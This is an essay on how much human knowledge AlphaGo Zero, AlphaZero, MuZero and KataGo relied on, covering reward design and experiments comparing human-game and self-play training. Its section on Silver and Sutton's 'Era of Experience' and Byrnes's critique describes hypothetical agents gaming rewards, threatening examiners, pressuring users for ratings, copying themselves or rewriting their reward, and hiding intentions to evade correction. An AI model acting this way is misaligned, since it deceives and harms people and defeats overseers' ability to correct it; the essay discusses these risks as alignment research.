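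DeepMind's *Science* paper, published 11 months after Marcus's, contains an answer to part of this. Silver and colleagues use *tabula rasa* to mean learning without human knowledge or data specific to the game, and they cite "the same algorithm succeeding in multiple domains" as evidence. Any advice about Go hidden in the search or the network should have been useless or harmful in chess. But the search and network that DeepMind had developed for Go also worked in chess and shogi, with almost no changes to the settings.

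AlphaZero's success at chess and shogi as well as Go is good evidence that its design did not contain hidden Go strategy. It is weaker evidence against broader built-in knowledge, because the three games have much in common. Each has two players, no chance, no hidden information, a small square grid and rules that a programmer can write down exactly, and tree search suits all of them. Marcus accepted that the same machinery might be enough for any game of this type, and his doubts were about problems less like these games.

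The two sides disagree partly about words, since DeepMind's own lists of what it supplied include the rules, the board's shape and the symmetry. But Marcus also made a testable claim, which he thought indisputable, that DeepMind was unlikely to match its success if it really removed the human knowledge. AlphaZero had already managed without using symmetry in Go, and in 2019 DeepMind removed the rules from the search.

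### MuZero: learning a model of the rules

In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced AlphaZero's simulator with a neural network. Their program, MuZero, learns three functions. One turns the recent positions into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state. The third gives the policy and the value for any hidden state. The search uses these functions to grow its tree, without computing the real board position after a move.

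To train, MuZero turns a position from one of its games, say after move 40, into a hidden state. It then feeds in the next five moves from that game, one at a time. At each step, it trains the policy and value on the same kinds of target as AlphaZero, taken from the real game. The hidden state doesn't have to describe the board, so the network can leave out anything that doesn't help with these predictions.

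AlphaZero used the rules in three places within its tree, and MuZero does without them in all three:

- AlphaZero's simulator produced the position after each move, while MuZero predicts a new hidden state.
- AlphaZero removed illegal moves everywhere in the tree. MuZero does so only at the root, and the network learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its games.
- AlphaZero stopped a simulation when the game was over and used the true result. MuZero can carry on past the end, where training teaches the network to keep predicting the same result.

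MuZero still received a lot from the real game, which listed the legal moves at every turn, carried out the chosen move and gave the result at the end. This is like learning chess with a helper who never explains the rules but lists the legal moves each turn and says at the end who won.

MuZero's designers also kept AlphaZero's board encoding, its search formula and constants, its exploration noise and a slightly smaller version of its residual network. They designed a new format for feeding moves into the model. In chess, this format has separate planes for the starting square, the destination and the type of promotion. They also increased the chess history from 8 positions to 100 so that MuZero could predict draws correctly. That length matches the rule that 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move make a draw, so knowledge of the rules still influenced the design.

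When both programs ran 800 simulations per move, MuZero equalled AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, MuZero's learned model also matched AlphaZero's exact simulator in searches of 10 seconds per move, although its searches in training had taken about a tenth of a second. Exact rules inside the search were therefore not necessary to reach AlphaZero's strength in these games.

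This counts against the part of Marcus's prediction that concerned the rules. He had also expected DeepMind to need a broader set of built-in machinery to handle both board games and Atari. MuZero used essentially the same algorithm to play 57 Atari games from the screen image. It beat the previous best system in 42 of them but scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its designers adapted it for Atari by running fewer simulations, measuring errors in the value differently and adding layers to shrink the image.

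Other parts of Marcus's argument have not been refuted. MuZero kept the tree search and the convolutional network. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that longer searches helped far more in Go than in Atari, which supports his view that different built-in methods suit different problems. He also said he would be astonished if a version without convolution or an equivalent learned as well in a similar time. DeepMind's comparison of four network designs did not test this, because all four were convolutional.

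Human knowledge may greatly reduce the computation a program needs, even if the program could learn without it. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced the program KataGo, reports that adding Go-specific techniques to general improvements made self-play learning more efficient than the general improvements alone. *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) compared an algorithm that uses the exact rules with one that learns a model, on 9 × 9 Go and Othello, and concluded that the better choice may depend on the game.

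### Changing the rules of chess

MuZero had to discover the rules of ordinary chess. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) changed the rules. They trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and on nine variants, using the same settings each time. One variant removes castling, the move that normally takes the king to safety. In "torpedo" chess, pawns may advance two squares from anywhere on the board. In "pawn-sideways" chess, pawns may also step left or right, and in "self-capture" chess, players may take their own pieces.

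For each version, AlphaZero played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move. The researchers estimated each piece's value by fitting a simple formula that predicts the result from only the difference in piece counts, with a pawn fixed at 1.

| Rules | White's score | Games with a newly allowed move | Knight | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 51.8% | – | 3.05 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
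| No castling | 53.3% | – | 2.97 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Self-capture | 52.6% | 52.5% | 3.10 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
| Torpedo | 56.8% | 94% | 2.25 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | 52.8% | 99.6% | 1.80 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The estimates for ordinary chess are close to the values beginners learn, which are 3 for a knight, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. When pawns can move sideways, they become so useful that a queen is worth only about six pawns. Sideways moves made up 11.4% of all moves in that variant. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on the study, found some of the resulting patterns "alien" because a player can always rearrange the pawns, so no weakness among them is permanent.

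Removing castling also changed AlphaZero's openings. In ordinary chess, it strongly favours the Berlin Defence when White starts by moving the king's pawn two squares. Kramnik had used this solid opening in his 2000 title match against Kasparov. White's main reply to it is to castle, so that line is unavailable without castling. AlphaZero's policy then spreads over many more continuations. The researchers estimate that the number of plausible sequences over the next 20 single moves rises from 20 billion to 810 billion.

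AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but much of what looks like its own style comes from the rules, which people made and revised over centuries. Modern chess dates from the 15th century, and earlier versions had a much weaker queen and no castling.

The experiment also supports DeepMind's side of the argument. AlphaZero developed coherent and distinctive ways of playing each variant, even though there were no human games to compare with its own and no established strategy that the designers could have built in by accident. How well it played is less certain, because Tomašev and colleagues had no strong opponents to measure it against. They relied on Kramnik's judgement and on the assumption that such small rule changes would leave its strength about the same.

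### The inventory

The table lists the human inputs other than the reward and the search. "Not measured" means DeepMind's experiments give no separate figure for that input.

| Input | Who chose it | Later removed or changed? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules inside the search | The games' traditions; DeepMind programmed them | Yes, in MuZero | No loss of strength in chess, shogi or Go |
| Legal moves at each turn, and the final result | The games' traditions | No, MuZero kept both | Not measured |
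| Tromp-Taylor scoring in Go training | DeepMind | No, AlphaZero kept it for games that reach the length limit | Not measured |
| Limit on game length | DeepMind | Adapted to each game | Not measured |
| Board planes with eight positions of history | DeepMind | MuZero used 100 positions in chess, and screen images in Atari | Not measured |
| Spatial format for chess and shogi moves | DeepMind | Yes, in a test with a plain list | Slightly slower training, almost the same result |
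| Symmetry in Go | DeepMind | Yes, in AlphaZero | No loss of strength, but at least four times as many games |
| Residual blocks | DeepMind, from image recognition | Only in a test with a shallower plain network | More than 600 Elo points |
| One network for policy and value | DeepMind | Only in a test with separate networks | About 600 Elo points |
| Handcrafted Go features, rollouts and the ban on filling eyes | DeepMind and earlier Go programmers | Yes, in AlphaGo Zero | Not measured separately; the program became stronger overall |

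## Choosing the reward: winning, drawing or the margin

DeepMind's researchers also chose the reward. In AlphaGo Zero it is +1 for winning a game of Go and −1 for losing. AlphaZero adds 0 for a draw, because chess and shogi games can end without a winner. Neither program receives any reward before the game ends, so capturing a queen or surrounding 20 points of territory counts only through its effect on the result.

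The reward also does not depend on how long a win takes or how large it is. Silver and colleagues published a self-play game from 70 hours into the three-day run, which White won by half a point, the smallest possible margin with a komi of 7.5. In training, that win earned the same reward as a win by 50 points.

### From one result to a label for every position

The game's result becomes the value target, or label, for every position in it. If White wins a game of 200 moves, the 100 positions with White to move get +1 and the 100 with Black to move get −1. Some of these labels are misleading. If Black was winning until a blunder at move 151, the earlier positions with Black to move still get −1.

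Such errors tend to average out over many games. If the player to move wins 95 out of 100 games from similar positions, the value settles near 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. In a game without draws, the value v and the winning probability p are therefore related by v = 2p − 1.

One result per game is still very little information. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* explains that if a program loses because it misjudged one region of the board, the label −1 doesn't show which region. KataGo's network therefore also learns to predict who will own each point at the end and what the score will be. These predictions add detail to the feedback, but they don't by themselves change the program's goal.

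A practical advantage of a win/loss reward over the margin is that games can stop early. When AlphaGo Zero resigns, the winner is clear and the game's positions can be labelled. With a reward based on the margin, the program would have to play out the game or estimate its final score.

### A safe win or a big win

Suppose a Go program must choose between two moves. Move A has a 95% chance of winning by half a point, and move B has a 90% chance of winning by 20 points. If the program loses, it loses by the same margin whichever move it chose.

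| Move | Chance of winning | Margin, won or lost | Value | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.5 points | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45 points |
| B | 0.90 | 20 points | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.80 × 20 = 16 points |

AlphaGo Zero would play A, because 0.90 is more than 0.80. A program whose reward was the margin would play B and lose twice as often. If B's chance of winning fell to 52%, playing it would be a terrible choice in a match where only the winner matters. The program would still play B, because B's expected margin would be 0.8 points, compared with 0.45 for A.

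### Why a winning program gives points away

Commentators on AlphaGo's matches noticed that once it was ahead, the program often played endgame moves that gave up a point or two for no obvious reason. Go players call such moves slack. The win/loss reward can produce them.

Sometimes the program gives up points to make a win more likely. Giving up two points to settle a complicated corner might raise its chance of winning from 97% to 98%, and a smaller margin doesn't reduce the reward for a win.

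At other times the program gains nothing, because several moves all seem certain to win and their values are almost equal. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* points out that when values are equal, the search visits moves roughly in proportion to the policy. Training on those visits mostly repeats what the network already suggested. If the network tends to waste a point in won positions, this process does not correct it.

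The final margin is therefore a poor measure of how far ahead AlphaGo was, and a slack move is weak evidence that it misunderstood the endgame. Losing by half a point gives the same reward, −1, as losing by 60 points, so a program in a lost position gains nothing by reducing the margin and may try moves that work only if its opponent makes an unlikely mistake.

The KataGo paper observes that strong human players do something similar in many strategy games, choosing simple moves when they are winning and looking for complications when they are losing. But a large lead protects a player against their own misjudgements. If a program wrongly evaluates a group of stones as safe, it may still win with a 20-point lead but not with a half-point lead. The win/loss reward favours building a larger lead for this protection only to the extent that the network's value already reflects the risk.

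### KataGo's score term

KataGo's designer wanted a program that would be more useful for analysing human games and for playing handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. A program rewarded only for winning is awkward for both uses. Someone studying the endgame wants to know which move gains the most points, even if every move wins. In a handicap game, the stronger side starts so far behind that the program's values for its moves may all be close to −1, which makes it hard to tell good moves from bad ones.

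KataGo therefore adds a score term to the usual reward for winning. For a game that ends with a margin of x points, its total utility is:

utility = (+1 for a win or −1 for a loss) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

- c sets the importance of the score. It was 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main run and 0.4 after that.
- x₀ is the margin that the network predicts at the start of the search.
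- b is the width of the board, which is 19 for a full-sized one.
- arctan is a function that rises steeply near zero and flattens out on both sides. Multiplying it by 2/π keeps the result between −1 and 1.

With c at 0.4, scoring one point more than predicted is worth about as much as 0.7 percentage points of winning probability. Ten extra points are worth about 6 percentage points, and a hundred are worth about 18. Because the curve flattens, the program doesn't take large risks for an unlikely big win. Resetting x₀ before every search keeps the steep part of the curve near the expected result, so an extra point still has value when the program is 40 points ahead or behind.

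In the example, suppose the network expects to win by half a point. The score term is then almost zero for A and about 0.16 for B. The totals are 0.90 for A and 0.96 for B, so KataGo would play B. It would go back to A if B's chance of winning fell below about 87%. This is a compromise between AlphaGo Zero, which would never accept a lower chance of winning for more points, and the margin-maximising program, which would accept 52%. (In a real search, KataGo averages the score term over a range of predicted margins instead of just two.)

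The score term changed KataGo's objective, but the paper doesn't measure its effect on playing strength. One test run left out the score and ownership *predictions*, and it took about 1.65 times as much training as the full program would have needed to reach the same level. That result concerns how fast the network learns and shouldn't be credited to the score term.

### What a draw is worth

AlphaGo Zero could treat its value as a probability of winning because its games of Go always had a winner. For chess and shogi, Silver and colleagues replaced that probability with the expected outcome:

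value = probability of winning − probability of losing

This matches chess tournament scoring, where a win is worth 1 point, a draw ½ and a loss 0. The expected tournament score is (value + 1) / 2. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839 in its main match against Stockfish, for an average outcome of 0.149 and a score of 57.45%.

Counting a draw as half a win affects how much risk the program takes. Suppose it has to choose between a solid move and a sharp one:

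| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | AlphaZero's value | Expected points with 3 for a win and 1 for a draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 10% | 88% | 2% | 0.08 | 1.18 |
| Sharp | 40% | 25% | 35% | 0.05 | 1.45 |

AlphaZero would play the solid move. Under football league scoring, shown in the last column, it would do better with the sharp one. The rules of chess define when a game is drawn, but tournament organisers decide how a draw compares with a win.

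Zero is also the only reward for a draw that suits AlphaZero's search. The search reverses the sign of a position's value to get its value for the opponent, which works only if one side's gain equals the other's loss. If both players received −⅓ for a draw, as they would under rescaled football scoring, the search would wrongly value the draw at +⅓ for the opponent.

AlphaZero estimates the expected result of a position as a single number, so a certain draw and a position that each side wins half the time both have a value of 0. This matters in chess because, as Silver and colleagues note, experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw. If they are right, every sound opening move would have a value of 0 against a perfect opponent. AlphaZero can learn to prefer moves that are hard to answer only because its training opponent, a copy of itself, sometimes answers them badly.

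### Rewards without a rulebook

In all these cases, the rules identify the winner or count the points, and people only have to decide how much each outcome is worth. Removing human games from training therefore did not change the goal. AlphaGo Zero had no examples of good play, but it had an exact test of whether it had won, which applied to every final position it could reach. It could not interfere with the test, because it could only make legal moves or resign.

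Most tasks outside games have no such test. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes a way for systems to learn these tasks from experience. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning. They argue that systems trained mainly on human data, such as the large language models behind chatbots, cannot go far beyond what people already know. They say AlphaZero discovered new strategies for itself, and they think the field lost this ability when it turned to human data.

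They also acknowledge a limit of that precedent, which is that programs of AlphaZero's generation handled "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards" and never progressed to open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill-defined.

Their essay distinguishes two sources of reward. With the first, which they call human prejudgement, an expert rates a proposed action before anyone knows how it will turn out. A system trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. A *grounded* reward comes from what happens after the action. An expert who rates a cake recipe is prejudging it, while a person who eats the cake and says whether it was good provides a grounded reward. Exam results, heart rate, the strength of a new material and carbon dioxide levels could also be grounded rewards.

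Silver and Sutton accept that maximising one such measurement would not give people an assistant they could steer. They suggest a reward with two levels:

1. A user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network turns the goal into a reward by combining measurements, perhaps heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.
3. The agent learns by trial and error to increase that reward.
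4. The user reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the combination.

A little human feedback could then direct a great deal of independent learning. The essay's best example of progress outside games is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another 100 million by working with software that checks proofs. AlphaProof is good evidence that learning from experience can work beyond board games, but weaker evidence that it can work with ill-defined rewards, because a proof checker's test of success is as strict as the rules of Go.

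### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes (2025), who works full-time on making reinforcement learning agents safe, agrees with much of this in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He too expects powerful future AI to have more in common with MuZero than with language models. But he objects that “The Era of Experience” does not say which reward would make such an agent want what its users want.

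He tests the proposed rewards by asking how a very capable agent could increase them. It could raise a step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker. An agent that had to improve someone's Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner. User feedback has the same weakness, because an agent could pressure people into giving good ratings. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

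Byrnes thinks the two-level scheme does not solve the problem. He calls the available combinations of measurements a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every combination leads a capable agent to behave dangerously, a clever method of choosing among them doesn't help.

He also raises a problem that would remain even if the reward were right. Agents of this kind judge their plans by a learned value, which only approximates the reward and may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. The reward can correct the value after a bad plan, but that is too late if the plan was to copy the agent to another computer or to rewrite its reward.

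Byrnes also thinks human data supplies habits of behaviour as well as skill. A language model learns to continue human text, so it picks up those habits, including much ordinary decency. An agent that learns only from rewards can observe how people behave and still have no motivation to behave that way. If he is right, removing human examples is much riskier outside games than in Go, where the definition of winning doesn't depend on them.

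### Can people correct a bad reward in time?

Silver and Sutton write that long-running agents would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems which move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. But they expect that people could often correct a bad reward step by step. In their example, an agent is told to make paperclips, and its reward would change at signs of human concern, before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set each other goals and revise them when someone games the system, and they add that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

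In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver made a similar case for feedback based on human distress and well-being. He also said, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers", and called for an enormous amount of research.

KataGo is a small example of the kind of correction they have in mind. A win/loss reward produced play that was less useful for studying the endgame, so its designer trained a program with a reward that took points into account. Byrnes accepts that this cycle of training, checking and changing works well today, and he expects it to keep working for some time. He thinks it will fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by hiding its intentions. A Go program cannot do this, so success in Go does not help settle the disagreement.

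Neither side has tested its case on the kind of agent they discuss. Silver and Sutton sketch a reward but offer no working version. Byrnes reasons from how the algorithms work and from failures in simpler systems, such as a boat in a racing game that collected points by driving in circles. His specific examples are still hard to dismiss, because Silver and Sutton's essay names the measurements and the feedback but does not explain what would stop an agent from manipulating them.

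Byrnes thinks a good reward probably exists, since people can be both capable and kind. He hopes to learn from how the human brain makes kindness feel rewarding, but says nobody yet knows how it does this. He also considers rewarding only short-term results. That might make an agent less dangerous, but it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

### Later statements

Both sides have since restated their positions. In *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), Byrnes argued that specification gaming will return as a serious problem because programmers write reward functions in code rather than natural language. That December he published the post *We need a field of Reward Function Design*.

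Sutton presented the essay's ideas in a talk, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, which Amii released in July 2025. Physics World reports that Silver showed a video of a baby playing with toys at a scientific meeting to illustrate how a system might learn from experience. He repeated his criticism of language models in an interview with *WIRED* in April 2026, according to *The Shape of the Ask*, an essay on Silver and Sutton's proposal.

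Silver has also left DeepMind to pursue the idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. Sovereign AI (2026), a British investor in the company, says Ineffable is building systems that learn "beyond the limits of human-generated data". Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reported that the company had raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, and that it aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. As Kahn describes the method, the person training the model sets the reward, and in Go that person could take it from the rules.

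## Isolating the effect of human games

A fair test of what human games contribute needs two programs with the same network, search and computing power, only one of which learns from human games. Each training run should be repeated, since chance can affect the result of a single run. Training should also continue until neither program is improving, because the program that learns faster may not end up stronger.

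A test of the effect of human games could compare imitation with self-play by training one program only on human games and another only on games against itself. Or it could compare a human start with a random start by training two programs through self-play, one of which has first learned from human games. DeepMind's claim that human data can hold a program back is mainly about the human start, because AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master both learned from human games and then trained through self-play.

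DeepMind published three comparisons, and none of them meets every condition.

| AlphaGo Zero against | How the opponent learned | Same network? | Same search? | Same computing power? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained control | Human games only | Yes | Yes | Same three days, but the control spent nothing on self-play | AlphaGo Zero ahead within 24 hours |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play | No | No | No | 100–0 |
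| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | Same design, different input | Same, plus rollouts | Same in the match, unknown in training | 89–11 |

### The human-trained control

As a control, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same 20-block architecture as AlphaGo Zero's on human games from the KGS server. Its policy target was 1 for the move the human chose and 0 for every other move, whereas AlphaGo Zero's policy target was each move's share of the search visits. Its value target was the winner of the human game. After training, it played with a tree search of 0.4 seconds per move, as AlphaGo Zero's network did. It never trained on its own games, so its training data did not change as it improved.

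The researchers also gave the value error only a hundredth of its usual weight in the loss, because an earlier network had memorised the results of KGS games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported that the earlier network's error was 0.19 on the games it trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The control's error on new KGS games was 0.185. The control also predicted 60.4% of the moves in those games, compared with 57% for AlphaGo Fan's policy network. It was a very good imitator by the standards of 2017, so it was not an easy opponent for AlphaGo Zero.

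The control was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), a book on chess programs, puts the crossover at about 20 hours and has the control levelling off near 3,500 Elo after about 40 hours, some 500 points below AlphaGo Zero. Under the usual Elo formula, a 500-point lead means winning about 95% of games.

Since the control had stopped improving, more training time alone would probably not have closed the gap. But several other differences could have contributed to it:

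- AlphaGo Zero learned from 4.9 million games. The KGS collection behind AlphaGo Fan held about 160,000.
- The KGS games came mostly from strong amateurs, while AlphaGo Zero's later games came from a player much stronger than they were.
- A human game shows one move per position. The search's visit shares also show how promising the alternatives were.
- AlphaGo Zero used a great deal of hardware to generate its games. The human games cost DeepMind almost no computation.

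DeepMind could have separated some of these causes. To compare network designs, it trained the same 20-block network on a fixed set of 2 million self-play games. A match between that network and the control would have compared self-play games with human games when neither set could improve during training, but Silver and colleagues do not report one.

The control is therefore good evidence that, with this network and search, self-play produces a stronger player than imitating human games. It cannot show whether starting from human games would have hurt AlphaGo Zero, because the control had no further training by self-play, as AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master did.

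Imitation did not limit the control to the level of the players it copied, either. Its rating of about 3,500 is above the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten a professional 5–0, although the two ratings come from different sets of games. More direct evidence comes from CrazyAra, a program for crazyhouse, a chess variant in which captured pieces can return to the board. Its network, described in *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019), learned from 569,537 human games and no self-play. With a tree search, CrazyAra beat the 2017 world champion, Justin Tan, by four games to one. Tan's rating was more than 400 points above the average in CrazyAra's training games.

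### Predicting professional moves and results

Silver and colleagues also tested how well each network predicted professional games from GoKifu, an online collection. In the move test, a prediction was correct if the network's most probable move, without search, matched the professional's.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error on professional results |
|---|---|---|
| Human-trained, 20 blocks, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
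| Self-taught, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

In 1,000 professional positions, the human-trained network would choose the professional's move about 543 times and the smaller self-taught network about 490 times. The human-trained network was better at predicting moves even though it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues concluded that AlphaGo Zero "may be learning a strategy that is qualitatively different to human play".

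A difference of 53 moves in 1,000 only weakly supports that conclusion. The human-trained network failed to predict 457 of the 1,000 moves even though its policy was trained only on human moves, so much of the disagreement has nothing to do with self-play. Many Go positions have several good moves, and a program that prefers a different one from the professional's loses accuracy even if its strategy is the same. The 40-block network was also stronger than the 20-block network, yet it matched the professionals' moves more often. Its greater size and longer training could both explain this, but the figures do not show that programs play less like humans as they get stronger.

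The errors in the last column measure how well the value predicts who won. The value is first converted to a probability of winning between 0 and 1. The error is the squared difference between that probability and the actual result (1 or 0), averaged over all positions. A network that always gave both sides a 50% chance would score 0.25. The human-trained network's error was 17% lower than that, and the smaller self-taught network's was 29% lower.

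The accepted manuscript of the paper is inconsistent about which network better predicted the results of professional games. The text says supervised learning was better, but the human-trained network has the larger error in the table. *Neural Networks for Chess* offers a likely explanation. According to its reading of the training curves, the human-trained network was better for about the first 15 hours and the self-taught network was better after that. The table is the better guide to their final accuracy because it describes the networks after training.

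AlphaGo Zero therefore learned to judge positions from professional games without having seen any of those games. Part of its advantage may come from the control's training on amateur games, in which players more often lose from winning positions. The low weight on the value error may also have held the control back. Here too, greater strength did not always bring better prediction, as the 40-block network's error was slightly larger than the weaker 20-block network's. This may be because a program can be right about who is winning and still be wrong about the result if the professional who was ahead later made a mistake.

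### The match with AlphaGo Lee

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero's rating passed that of AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, DeepMind played the two against each other under the conditions of the Seoul match, with two hours per player plus three extra 60-second periods. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games. It ran on one machine with four TPUs, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs spread over many machines.

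A score of 100–0 sets only a lower limit on the difference in strength. A player who wins 97% of games has about a 5% chance of winning 100 in a row, so the result implies a lead of at least about 600 Elo points. In DeepMind's test of network designs, switching from AlphaGo Lee's network to AlphaGo Zero's added about 1,200 points. The new network could therefore have produced a score close to 100–0 even if the human games had made no difference.

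The two programs also differed in their input, search and learning algorithm, so the match shows only that a program trained without human games can beat the program that beat Lee Sedol, and do so on a twelfth as many chips.

### The match with AlphaGo Master

AlphaGo Master is a much closer comparison because it used the same network design, learning algorithm and tree search as AlphaGo Zero, and also played on four TPUs. If DeepMind followed AlphaGo Zero's procedure after the initial training on human games, those games could affect later training only through the weights they produced and the self-play games that resulted from those weights.

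In a tournament at five seconds per move, the 40-day AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 and AlphaGo Master reached 4,858. The difference is 327 points, so the expected score for AlphaGo Zero is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−327/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.152) ≈ 0.87

In a separate match with two hours per player, AlphaGo Zero won 89 games and lost 11. That is very close to the predicted 87%, and it suggests that the extra thinking time favoured neither program much. With only 100 games, the true winning rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 94%, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 250 to 470 points. (The manuscript prints the rating formula with *e* in place of 10. That version would predict only 69%, but it would also make a 200-point lead worth 62%, and the paper itself equates 200 points with 75%.)

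Most of the progress after the Lee Sedol match did not depend on removing human games. AlphaGo Zero's tournament rating was 1,446 points higher than AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739. AlphaGo Master, which still started from human games, had already gained 1,119 of those points, or about 77%. A chart published by Silver and Hassabis shows that hardware use also fell from 48 TPUs to four between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, with no further fall for AlphaGo Zero.

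Removing human games could account for at most the remaining 327 points in the tournament, unless AlphaGo Master had advantages that hid a larger effect.

AlphaGo Master used handcrafted input and rollouts similar to those that had helped AlphaGo in 2016. AlphaGo Fan's policy network predicted 57.0% of KGS moves with the handcrafted input and 55.7% with only the board and recent moves. The version of AlphaGo that combined rollouts with the value network won at least 95% of its games against versions that used other combinations. If these features still helped in 2017, AlphaGo Master lost in spite of them, and starting from human games may have lowered its rating by more than the 327 points that separated it from AlphaGo Zero. But AlphaGo Master's value network was much better than the 2016 one, and DeepMind's tuning had given rollouts less and less weight. If rollouts had become a waste of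 computing time, they could explain part of the defeat.

Training time is another possible cause. AlphaGo Zero's larger run lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The paper's description of AlphaGo Master gives neither the length of its training nor the number of blocks in its network. AlphaGo Zero needed about 21 days to reach AlphaGo Master's level, so if DeepMind had stopped the run after two weeks, AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, would have been the stronger program. Without knowing how long AlphaGo Master trained and whether it was still improving, nobody can tell whether its potential strength was lower or it just trained for less time.

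DeepMind could have isolated the effect of human games by starting AlphaGo Zero's self-play from the weights of the human-trained control and changing nothing else. If that program had levelled off below the one that started from random weights, human games would have been the likely cause. If both had reached the same level, human games would only have saved time. The AlphaGo Zero paper reports no such run, so its evidence that a human start lowers final strength comes from AlphaGo Master, which differed from AlphaGo Zero in all the ways described above.

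### The human-trained policy inside AlphaGo's search

An experiment with AlphaGo Fan had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The human-trained policy guided the search better than the refined policy, even though the refined policy was the stronger player without search. Silver and colleagues suggested in 2016 that this was because people choose a greater variety of moves.

The search formula shows why this could matter. Suppose move A's average value stays at 0.10, move B is better but untried, and the constant c is 1. If the policy gives A a probability of 0.45 and B 0.25, the search tries B on its third simulation. If the policy gives A 0.95 and B 0.001, the search needs nearly 12,000 simulations to try B for the first time. The concentrated policy may be right more often, but the search needs far more simulations to detect its mistakes.

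The explanation is plausible, but the paper describes no test of it. One could test it by moving some of the refined policy's probability from its most probable move to the alternatives and seeing whether the search improved. If it did, the advantage would come from variety in the moves, which does not have to come from human play.

The value network gave the opposite result. AlphaGo was stronger when this network learned from the refined policy's games than from the human-trained policy's games. The best program in 2016 therefore used a network trained on human games to suggest moves and one trained on self-play games to evaluate positions.

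AlphaGo Zero's training avoids much of the problem with the concentrated policy, because it learns from the share of search visits each move received, and those visits can be spread over several good moves. The 2016 finding is therefore evidence against one way of refining a policy by self-play, but is only weak evidence about whether AlphaGo Zero would have gained from human games.

### Later programs with a human start

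CrazyAra later went through both stages. Czech (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crazyhouse*, started self-play from a network trained on human games, as the first AlphaGo had done. One of his aims was to reduce the amount of data self-play needs. He generated a million self-play games in 18 days on three graphics processors. After 50 updates of the network, the program played 100 games against a version of Stockfish adapted to chess variants. It won 61, drew 3 and lost 36.

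AlphaZero used 44 million games for ordinary chess and thousands of TPUs to play them. The comparison is loose, because crazyhouse has shorter games and few draws, and Stockfish was less dominant in it. But Czech's result shows that a program that starts from human games can still beat a strong conventional engine, and can do so with only a million games. The match against Stockfish doesn't show how far a program that started from random play would have got with the same number of games.

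Czech also argues that human games might offer more than a head start, because a large collection contains the habits of many different players, which makes a network less likely to miss an important idea. In self-play, a new network may learn to exploit the weaknesses of the previous one without becoming better in general, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind's argument about a ceiling depends on the assumption that human habits narrow what a program explores, but if Czech is right, they could also broaden it. The match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master cannot separate the two effects.

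### How well self-taught chess networks predict people

Chess offers much larger tests of whether self-taught programs choose human moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and two colleagues, 2020) describes a program called Maia. It uses the network of Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source version of AlphaZero, but was trained on human games instead of self-play. Maia has nine versions, each trained on 12 million games between players in one narrow range of ratings on the chess site Lichess.

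The test covered nine groups of players, from amateurs rated 1100 to strong club players rated 1900, with about 500,000 positions per group. It left out each player's first five moves, which people often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock.

The best self-taught version of Leela matched at most 46% of human moves, while the best version of Maia matched almost 53%. Each version of Maia did best on players near the level it had learned from. Leela showed no such pattern, and one version matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

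Maia predicted human moves best without a search. Adding even a short tree search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, because search favours stronger moves over the ones a person would play. Here again, a change that improves play makes prediction worse. The match rates of a full playing program and a network without search are therefore not directly comparable.

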